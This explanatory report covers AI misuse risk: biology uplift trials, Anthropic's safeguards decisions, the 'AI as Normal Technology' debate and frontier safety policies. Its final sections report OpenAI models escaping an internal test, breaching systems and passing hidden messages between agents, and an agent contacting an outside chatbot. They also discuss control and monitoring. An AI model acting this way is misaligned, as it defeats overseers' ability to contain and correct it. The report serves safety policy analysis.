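Suppose a group has a 50% chance of getting through each of the five stages (an invented figure), and so about a 3% chance of getting through all five. A model that made success at the information stage certain would only double the overall chance, to about 6%. If the model's advice instead raised the chance at every stage to 70%, the overall chance would be about 17%, more than five times the original. The danger therefore depends heavily on how many stages the advice helps with, and a model's exam results are poor evidence of that number.

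### The safeguards decision of May 2025

Anthropic's safety policy has one capability threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. A model crosses the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it to catastrophic effect. The second concerns better-equipped people, such as a moderately funded team with its own experts, and new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 did.

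In May 2025, Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4 and did not know whether the model could give that much help with known weapons. Its policy required stronger safeguards for any model that had reached a threshold or that the company had not yet shown to be far enough below one. Anthropic had shown this for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reports that Opus 4 had not technically passed the threshold, but that the company could not rule it out. Anthropic released the model with the stronger safeguards and said it might remove them if further tests showed that Opus 4 didn't need them.

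According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the safeguards were ready because the company had decided to prepare them while Sonnet 3.7 was still its newest model, in anticipation of models that might need them. Separate AI systems called classifiers read users' requests and the model's answers in real time and block a narrow class of material related to weapons. They are meant to stop long chains of expert help, so a user can still look up a single fact found in any textbook. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights from theft. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out under that limit, which gives the company a better chance of noticing.

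Anthropic therefore acted when it was no longer confident that a model was below the threshold, without waiting for evidence that the model was above it. Waiting for conclusive evidence would have delayed action by at least sixteen months, because in September 2026 Anthropic still found it difficult to say with full confidence whether its much stronger Claude Mythos 5.1 passed the known-weapons threshold. It treated that model as if it did.

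### Novices in a laboratory

An *uplift trial* is an experiment that measures how much a model helps people with a task. Some participants use AI while others have only the internet or other ordinary tools, and the uplift is the difference between the two groups' results.

Most such trials take place at a desk. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for example, 57 novices answered biology questions or did biological work that needed only a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial in a real laboratory. The trial began on 26 June 2025, a few weeks after the release of Opus 4, which was one of the models participants could use. It is therefore a rare chance to check a safeguards decision against later evidence.

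The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience, and four in five were undergraduates. They worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that together resembled making a virus. The virus they worked with was harmless. Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

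Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant across all the participants. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped a little, but it may have slightly reduced the chance of success, and it is unlikely to have tripled it. People with AI tended to get further before they failed, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

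This is much less than one would expect from the models' test scores, since the best models were already beating experts on written questions about laboratory work. But a novice cannot easily tell a good answer from a bad one, and in one of the tasks the models often recommended the wrong materials. Some skills are also hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI users found the models less helpful by the end of the trial than in the second week. In the one task where the researchers could check, those who used AI most were no more likely to succeed.

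These results do not show that the models were safe. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of people without AI and 40% of people with it to finish. Only nine people finished, so the trial had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. A real novice would find the work much harder without the fully equipped laboratory and supplies that participants were given. But participants had to stop after eight weeks and could not study at home or ask anyone for help.

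In hindsight, the safeguards on Opus 4 may have been unnecessary against novices. Anthropic could not have known this at the time, because the results came out in February 2026, nine months after the release, and even then they were too imprecise to show whether the safeguards were needed.

### Plans on paper

Before it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic ran two trials with PhD biologists who had no experience with weapons. They had up to 16 hours and used a version of the model without its safeguards. In one trial, they wrote complete laboratory instructions for producing a known virus that is difficult to work with. Graders checked the instructions for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

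| Who wrote the instructions | Attempts | Average critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview by itself | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six others who had only the internet. Their instructions still fell well short of the level that Anthropic had decided in advance to treat as notable, an average below 1.8 errors, and even the best had two. The comparison between models is rough, because the groups were small and the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. The model did about as well alone as with a biologist, which suggests that the biologists were not catching many of its mistakes. Anthropic adds that even with perfect instructions, there would be a large gap between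 having them and carrying them out in the laboratory, because the work is hard even for experts.

In the other trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophe with a biological agent. All ten had the model, so the graders could compare their plans only with earlier results. Every plan had at least one critical shortcoming, and the graders thought the results were about as good as those with earlier models. Several times, the model elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it.

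Specialists who tested the model, by contrast, consistently produced largely feasible scenarios. Anthropic asked more than a dozen experts to rate the model's help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which meant that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Nobody gave it a 4, the rating for insights that only a few people in the world could provide. Anthropic had said beforehand that a median of 2 would be a meaningful sign of ability at the known-weapons threshold. It kept the stronger safeguards on the model and judged that the model did not cross the novel-weapons threshold.

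### Replacing a scarce specialist

That judgement depended on how Anthropic interpreted its own rule. The company conceded in April that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave "significant help" to people who might develop novel weapons, just by making them more productive. It said this was not the danger it had in mind and that it would probably revise the wording.

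By June it had done so. A model now crosses the novel-weapons threshold if it can substitute for the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is the main obstacle to such a weapon, so that a well-funded team would no longer have to recruit one. The new wording is clearer, but it also means a model can greatly speed up a team that already has its specialists and remain below the threshold.

In the same month, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 against this definition with a beneficial task, designing a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Six biologists, three of whom specialised in plant diseases, each worked with an expert in using AI. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams that had one. The teams took 16 hours, and the graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

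Attack planning went less well. Five teams, each made up of a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled AI user, planned a catastrophe with the model's help, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was below the novel-weapons threshold, but called this "much less clear" than for earlier models and said the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. As in 2025, Anthropic added safeguards without waiting to be certain they were needed. Claude Fable 5, the version for the general public, got additional classifiers that pass requests about advanced biology to a weaker model.

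Acting early meant that the classifiers also diverted ordinary questions about symptoms and laboratory results. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that reduced such diversions by about 85%. By the company's later standard, most of the biology questions it had diverted over the previous two months had not needed diverting.

When Anthropic repeated the crop exercise for Mythos 5.1 in September, the specialist teams did slightly better, though graders could not reliably tell their work from the generalists'. The generalists' win in June may have been partly luck, since there were only six teams. Both rounds still suggest that the model closes most of the gap between a general biologist and a specialist, at least for planning. In another test, Anthropic's science fellows, who are not weapons experts, tried to design a dangerous agent. Their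 plans were only marginally feasible, while the experts' scenarios were largely feasible.

The newest results concern Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the model's system card, which reports graders' estimate that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The estimate for work done with Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. June's much larger figures came from a different task. No team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model still overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work and misjudged which technical details mattered.

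Anthropic again decided that the model was below the novel-weapons threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but wants to know what score would have changed the decision, and doubts that these exercises would reveal a sudden jump before it happened. In April, Anthropic did name one such score: if a third of its expert raters gave a model the top mark, it would treat that as a meaningful sign that the model might have crossed the threshold. By September no expert had given any model that mark. The doubt about sudden jumps is harder to answer, because each exercise involves a handful of teams for a couple of days, and the company cannot build a dangerous design to test whether it works.

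### How much time the physical steps give

For a novice, the physical steps cause a lag. Someone with stolen login details and a new hacking model could attack a hospital the same day, but in the laboratory trial, eight weeks were not enough for about 94% of the participants, even with the equipment and materials provided. During those weeks a real attacker might make a conspicuous purchase, fall ill or give up, and suppliers who screen orders could notice. The strongest version of the claim, that novices could attack on the day a model can first advise them, is therefore wrong by months at least, and perhaps by years.

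The lag is much shorter for a group that already has a laboratory, trained staff and a source of materials. Such a group may lack only some piece of knowledge, and the expert ratings suggest that models help groups like this most. The novice trial provides very little evidence about them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity, including biological misuse, that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. None of the biological cases involved a model of the Mythos class. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes five cases of researchers whose work with Claude could have aided weapons development, and says that the company banned accounts. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, goes further in The New York Times' *Anthropic says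 it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, calling them "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using AI. Such research often has peaceful uses too, so it is hard to establish the researchers' intentions from a chat record.

A government might also get around the safeguards. Anthropic said in June that a sophisticated state making a determined effort could have a significant chance of using Mythos 5 without them, for instance by stealing the weights. Anthropic did not think any state was making this a priority.

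The main reason to plan by the date a capability arrives is that a single success can be enough for a catastrophe. If twenty groups a year each had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing one, the chance that at least one would succeed over ten years would be about 18%. If AI doubled each group's chance, the overall chance would rise to about 33%. These numbers are invented, and the true ones could be far lower. Almost every attempt would still fail, and a trial with 153 people could not detect such a difference. A product that failed 998 times out of 1,000 would not sell, so it would have no effect on the economy, but a weapon with the same failure rate could kill millions of people.

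An attacker also doesn't have to wait for anyone else to adopt the technology. The risk depends on who can use the model without its safeguards, which a company partly controls. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while biomedical researchers have to apply for access to Mythos. This arrangement limits access only until somebody publishes the weights of a comparable model. AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind in hacking, but the gap in biology may be different.

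The physical steps in making a biological weapon take time, which defenders can use to catch an attacker or prepare for an attack. This delay is a poor reason to add safeguards later, because adding a classifier does not undo the advice that a group with a laboratory has already received.

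## AI as Normal Technology: slow economic change, faster misuse

In April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027* came out, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It is better known for arguing that AI will take decades to transform the economy. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they do expect AI to change the world a great deal. They also argue that society should rely mainly on defences that work whether or not an attacker used AI, and much less on keeping powerful models away from people. For example, a supplier can stop a biological attack by refusing a suspicious order.

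### Why the economy changes slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological progress into four stages. *Invention* is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, that increase what AI can do. *Innovation* is turning those methods into products. *Adoption* is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and *diffusion* is the wider process in which use spreads and firms, norms and laws adapt. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan gives an example from programming. The language model is the invention, and a code editor built around it is the innovation. Some people then use the editor to make simple apps for themselves, and much later everyone may expect software tailored to them.

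Capabilities arrive in the first of these stages, while most of the economic impact comes in the last, and obstacles slow progress at every stage. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because they had to learn on real roads, where mistakes can kill people. Tests can also mislead. Epic, a software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to make.

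Organisational change is often the slowest part of adopting a new technology. Electric power hardly showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. The large gains came only after factory owners rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

User counts can make AI use look greater than it is. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use took up only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) also distinguish deployment (making AI available) from diffusion (people using it). Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose one on any given day.

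The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, disagrees. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious institutions, although the boldest users set the pace. Doctors started using AI without waiting for their hospitals to buy a sepsis tool, and in one survey 76% said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. The surveys measured different uses, so both results may be right.

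Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument about economic growth, because AI has to be widely used before it affects national statistics. But a few bold users are enough to cause a disaster.

### Power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment, and think people who worry about superintelligence pay too much attention to intelligence and too little to power. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better tools. *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an October interview with Narayanan on The Ezra Klein Show, takes its title from this idea.

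In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, an AI system becomes dangerous in two steps. Its capabilities bring it power, and that power then leads to a loss of control. Researchers who fear superintelligence mostly expect the first step to happen, so they try to give powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent capable systems from gaining much power. For example, engineers can give a system access only to the files it needs, make its actions reversible, install automatic cut-offs, or have a simpler and more reliable AI system monitor it.

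"AI as Normal Technology" also predicts that organisations will test a system on unimportant work before trusting it with anything important. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible ignored traffic laws, its owners would switch it off long before they let it run a factory. Customers and regulators also push companies to be careful. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo took the lead, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and its owner decided to close it.

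For these reasons, they wrote in 2025 that benefits and risks both arise "primarily from AI deployment rather than from development". If this were true of every risk, a model would pose little danger while its developer kept it internal. But their guide says that companies can give a new capability to hundreds of millions of users almost at once. If one of those users is a criminal, harm can begin at deployment, years before the economic effects that depend on diffusion.

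### The exchange with Derek Thompson

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson praised the essay and agreed that growth and employment still looked ordinary. But he asked what would happen if the essay was wrong and AI began to improve itself. Cars changed the world, he wrote, but they "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". He also worried about hacking, biological weapons, and dangerous abilities that emerge unexpectedly. He thought these risks could force governments to take extraordinary measures, including stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

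Narayanan and Kapoor answered in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They wrote that how quickly AI changes people's jobs depends on diffusion. The danger from misuse depends on the *offence-defence balance*, meaning whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares. Attackers such as ransomware gangs can do harm without regulatory approval, staff training programmes or the other slow steps of organisational adoption.

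Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be adopted slowly, but they agree that this doesn't apply to attackers. Slow adoption was the part of their theory that could have delayed misuse until AI had changed the economy. Without it, their view implies the weakest form of the claim about timelines for misuse, that a catastrophe can come before AI has had much economic impact. They don't say this explicitly or predict a catastrophe, but they expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk.

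They do not accept that governments should respond by restricting AI. They consider a government action more extraordinary, and in need of stronger justification, the more it has of three features: it comes before anyone has demonstrated the harm, it limits the freedom of people other than the attackers, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. They note that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. It later lifted most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking.

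### The case for resilience

*Resilience* is society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast it with limiting who can obtain powerful AI, which they call "nonproliferation".

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection to restriction is that it gains little time. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to make and relatively easy to monitor, but the methods for building AI are widely known. They estimate that the public is at most a few months behind the best models. This was roughly right for hacking, since open-weight models took about five to seven months to catch up with Claude Mythos Preview.

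In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, explains why such gaps keep closing. The best model of the day costs more to train each year, but any fixed ability quickly gets cheaper to reproduce. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. She imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Because soil contains traces of uranium, inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land. Keeping a fixed AI ability away from terrorists indefinitely would likewise require more and more surveillance. Narayanan and Kapoor foresee licences for model releases and limits on open weights, and ask whether restrictions on researchers' travel would come next.

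"AI as Normal Technology" also expresses doubt that a model can tell good uses from bad. A marketer and a fraudster may both ask for a persuasive email, and only the fraudster's other software shows that the email is part of an attack. Email filters and secure browsers can stop the attack without knowing who wrote the message. This argument is less convincing for biology, where the request itself can reveal a good deal, although Anthropic's classifiers still diverted many harmless questions.

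Narayanan and Kapoor's historical example comes from software security. For years, automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program unexpected inputs until something breaks, have found flaws on a scale no person could match. Attackers could download the tools for free, but defenders gained more because they knew their own systems better and could test them more thoroughly. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that adapting to the internet was painful. Worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds took down leading shopping sites.

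The comparison works better for finding flaws than for exploiting them. A fuzzer may find a crash, but someone with skill still has to turn it into a break-in. Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in exploiting flaws. But an exploit is useless against a system whose owner has already fixed the flaw, so the danger depends heavily on how fast defenders make repairs.

In biology, Narayanan and Kapoor would guard the steps after an attacker gets advice. Laboratories that make genetic material could screen their orders better, governments could track dangerous materials, and trusted experts could look for gaps in both. Toner suggests better disease monitoring, stockpiles of protective equipment, and vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. These measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI, and governments can start on them without knowing when a model will cross a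 capability threshold. That is a large advantage because even Anthropic has struggled to say whether its own models have crossed one.

### Defences diffuse slowly too

Hospitals that want better security face the same obstacles that delay AI's economic benefits. Most defenders can't use AI until their organisation adopts it, a step that attackers can skip. The maintainers of open-source software are also still far behind in dealing with the flaws that Anthropic has reported to them.

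Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that resilience needs new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they think the US federal government is bad at all three. They say restricting a few companies is easier because the president can do it alone. When they wrote in May, the federal effort they cited was a letter in which members of Congress asked for better coordination on cyber risks.

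If defences spread slowly, even a short restriction can be valuable. Suppose the share of hospitals still open to a new kind of attack halves every *H* months after defenders get access to a model, and attackers get a comparable model *D* months after the defenders. The share of hospitals protected by the time attackers are ready is

*1 − 2<sup>−D/H</sup>*

With a six-month delay and a halving time of a year, 29% of hospitals are protected. If government funding for faster repairs cuts the halving time to three months, the same delay protects 75%. Without any delay, no hospital is protected on the first day, however fast the repairs. These numbers are invented, and real hospitals differ widely. Only the ratio of the delay (*D*) to the halving time (*H*) matters in this model, so doubling the delay does as much good as doubling the speed of repair. Restriction, which lengthens the delay, and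 resilience, which speeds up repairs, therefore work best together.

Toner calls the delay an "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can clearly see that a dangerous ability is coming, so better forecasts and later releases both lengthen it. Toner supports short restrictions to lengthen the buffer but opposes indefinite ones. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had also recommended adaptation as a complement to restriction. They thought restriction would become less feasible as more companies built advanced AI.

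Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to this position than their language suggests. They accept that restricting access may help in the short run and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. They call Project Glasswing important but insufficient. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more alarmed by Mythos Preview and says measures such as transparency laws and export controls on chips "are not enough". *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) warns that AI companies can change global security faster than governments can design rules.

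Some attacks will be hard to stop even if defenders have time to prepare. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but nobody can do that for the human immune system. Screening fails if an attacker finds one supplier that doesn't screen, and a government with its own laboratories may not need a supplier at all. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short to prevent catastrophic attacks, especially if several new threats arrive within a few years.

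### Danger inside the developer

Narayanan and Kapoor expect better defences against misuse to also help against AI systems with harmful goals. A well-protected power grid is harder for anyone to attack, including an AI system that has escaped. But this kind of protection would not stop a model from passing its faults on to its successor, because the model doesn't have to break into anything to do that.

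*Lab vs. Life* (2025), an analysis of the essay, reduces it to a prediction that there is no fast path to AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies, and a choice to keep people in charge without neglecting other safety measures. The AI Futures Project points out that the usual barriers to adoption hardly exist inside AI companies, whose employees are expert users and can use the newest models immediately.

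The evidence from 2026 mostly supports the AI Futures Project. Anthropic's staff quickly came to rely on Mythos Preview, and its most worrying behaviour appeared only in that internal use. OpenAI, however, behaved as Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to. After one of its models escaped its restrictions, the company suspended internal use of the model and didn't resume until it had added new monitoring. But a company can respond only to failures it notices, and customers can't punish it for a model they have never used.

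The AI Futures Project also argues that these methods of control will stop working as AI becomes more capable, just as an intelligence agency with excellent computer security still has to worry that its own employees are spies. Narayanan and Kapoor support some work on giving models the right goals, but they call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss, because further research might show that the true risk is zero. Their critics answer that predictions of a global coronavirus pandemic in early March 2020 also depended on unproven assumptions, and that waiting for proof was a mistake. The uncertainty about misalignment is a good reason to fund research, but not to delay precautions, since proof might arrive too late to use.

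In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Kokotajlo and two of his *AI 2027* co-authors. They agreed that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They also agreed that rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous and "potentially catastrophic". Such improvement would happen inside a company, before any diffusion, so here Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some danger could come before economic change even without misuse.

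Narayanan and Kapoor still doubt that AI can improve itself rapidly in a laboratory, because they expect the strongest systems to need long experience of the real world. In their 2025 guide, they acknowledged that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds a better one. In July, Narayanan (2026) wrote in *What will be left for us to work on?* that he still considered the framework correct "unless and until" such a break occurs. METR found in the autumn that AI had since begun to speed up research at Anthropic noticeably. That is well short of a runaway process, but it is a reason to check their assumption regularly.

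The answer also affects which policies are safe. Narayanan and Kapoor want to encourage open-weight models, partly so that more defenders can use them, but admit that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise governments to pursue such policies cautiously and be ready to change course. In November 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation that will gather evidence on both self-improvement and diffusion. Governments can learn about diffusion by surveying businesses, but they would need information from inside an AI company to learn in time that its models are rapidly improving themselves. This is why both sides of the joint statement want independent audits and stronger whistleblower protection.

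## Company safety policies: which stage triggers a safeguard

An AI company's *frontier safety policy* lists the abilities that worry the company most and the precautions it will take once a model has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. These early policies focused on testing models before public release.

METR criticised that choice in January 2025, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Testing before sale suits cars, toys and medicines because they mainly endanger the customer. But a powerful AI model can harm outsiders before it has any customers. Somebody could steal its weights, or employees could secretly use it for their own ends. The model itself could sabotage research, copy its weights to outside computers or recruit human supporters, perhaps while still in training.

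Theft is the hardest of these risks to end. A company can stop its staff from using a model or take it off the market, but someone could steal the weights for as long as the company keeps them. METR therefore wanted companies to secure their weights before developing more powerful models.

METR compared AI with research on dangerous pathogens and with nuclear technology, where developers must take strong security measures long before anyone uses the results. The comparison fits the timing of the risk, since a laboratory can leak a virus years before it has a vaccine to sell. It fits enforcement less well, because a regulator can close a laboratory or a reactor, whereas AI companies write their own safety policies and can revise them, as Anthropic did seven times between 2023 and May 2026.

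METR still wanted tests before release, because they can prevent misuse by customers. But it said companies should test for dangerous abilities before wide internal use at the latest, and before training a model should try to forecast what it will be able to do. It also asked for monitoring of internal use, published procedures and much stronger protection for whistleblowers. It conceded that openness raises the risk of theft, because thieves are less likely to go after a model they have never heard of.

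### The three policies compared

All three companies now have some rules that apply before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels. OpenAI will not release a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is dated 17 April 2026. The company says it looks for dangerous capability levels throughout a model's life. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reports that the previous version expanded oversight of internal deployments. According to a ConductAtlas summary, an internal body must approve a *safety case* (a written argument, supported by evidence, that the risk is acceptable) before the company deploys a model broadly.

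| | During training | Internal deployment | Public deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside the scope of its risk reports | Risk reports cover the model if Anthropic judges it significantly riskier than its public models | Risk reports cover every public model |
| OpenAI | Isolation from the internet and monitoring, with stronger safeguards at the Critical level | Safety review, including tests of the model's alignment and of how easy it is to monitor | Another safety review, with safeguards against misuse at the High level |
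| Google DeepMind | Checks for dangerous capability levels | Expanded oversight since 2025 | Approved safety case |

The companies' security standards also differ on threats from insiders, such as dishonest employees. Google DeepMind's new standard for misuse risks adds protection against insiders, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis that calls the update an improvement but criticises the company's reliance on its own judgement. Anthropic, by contrast, excluded sophisticated insiders in May 2025 from the threats that its stronger security standard had to stop.

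### Anthropic's change from thresholds to reports

Version 2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in October 2024, required the company to meet a fixed standard for protecting a model's weights, preventing its misuse, or both, once the model reached a capability threshold. If Anthropic could not meet the standard immediately, it had to reduce the risk by other means until the full safeguards were ready.

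Such a rule is easy to follow only if the company can tell whether a model has reached the threshold. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

Two weeks later, Anthropic made reports like this central to its policy. It introduced version 3.0 on 24 February to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent (Anthropic, 2026). The company now publishes regular *Risk Reports*, which estimate the combined risk from all its deployed models, and a roadmap of safety goals. The policy still has capability thresholds, including those for biological weapons and automated research, but it relies less on fixed safeguards that start when a model crosses one. A report can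 include several moderate risks that add up, which a single threshold would miss. It can also describe a serious danger without obliging the company to take any particular action.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had broken promises on which many people had based important decisions, and that it had designed the new policy mainly for flexibility. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, was more favourable in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It preferred that a company say honestly what it will do rather than make promises it won't keep, and it thought the reports would make Anthropic more transparent. But Anthropic still supplies most of the information itself, and GovAI also worried that rivals would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

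Later revisions dealt with parts of this criticism. Version 3.1 clarifies that Anthropic may pause development even when the policy does not require it. Version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, of 26 May, changes the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons and the rules for updates between regular reports.

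Anthropic published version 3.0 of its safety policy and its first Risk Report on 24 February, the same day it opened an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its staff. Under the policy, a Risk Report will cover an internal model if Anthropic determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Critics asked whether the February report should therefore have covered Mythos Preview.

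Anthropic may not yet have known how capable the model was. If it had wanted to keep the model out of the report, it could also have avoided suspicion by waiting a day before giving staff access. But it had been worried enough to add the 24-hour check before internal use, so it already had some reason to expect extra risk. It published a risk assessment of the model on 7 April, six weeks after staff started using it. The policy also did not require Anthropic's most cautious decision of the spring, which was to hold the model back from the public.

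### OpenAI's safeguards during training

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal hacking test. They got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They did it partly by passing messages between agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart, using files written to a service that supplied software packages. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release.

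A safeguard tied to public release would never have applied to that model. The Critical level did not trigger safeguards during the model's development either, because OpenAI rated no model Critical until September. The incident is strong evidence for METR's 2025 argument and shows that a model can do real damage before it reaches the threshold meant for the worst cases.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's response. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training in which models practise tasks and receive scores) on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. Before the incident, OpenAI had monitored internal deployments and its main training runs, but not every run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable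 as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers, which is a lot for a company short of chips.

The same announcement said that an upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, might warrant a Critical rating for hacking. OpenAI had reached that view on 7 August and, as Anthropic had done with biology, acted before it was certain, monitoring the model whenever it used tools. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

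But OpenAI had not prepared early enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted in April 2025 that the company still had to specify what it would do at the Critical level. Sixteen months later, many of Astra's training and testing jobs had to stop while engineers moved them to more secure systems. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023.

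In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI does not rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, so it keeps models off the internet and monitors them. Once employees use a model in their ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's chat system and its source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before allowing this access, it tests how the model behaves and whether its reasoning would reveal misconduct. Before public release, OpenAI adds further tests, including some by outsiders for the most capable models, and re-examines the alarms from internal use.

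On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training used a badly configured internet address service to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. In August, OpenAI had said that staff should pause an activity after a top-priority alert unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If this alert was top priority, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable model until 1 October. A person must still decide to cut off a model's output, but OpenAI's research control system can now do so within 35 seconds of the order.

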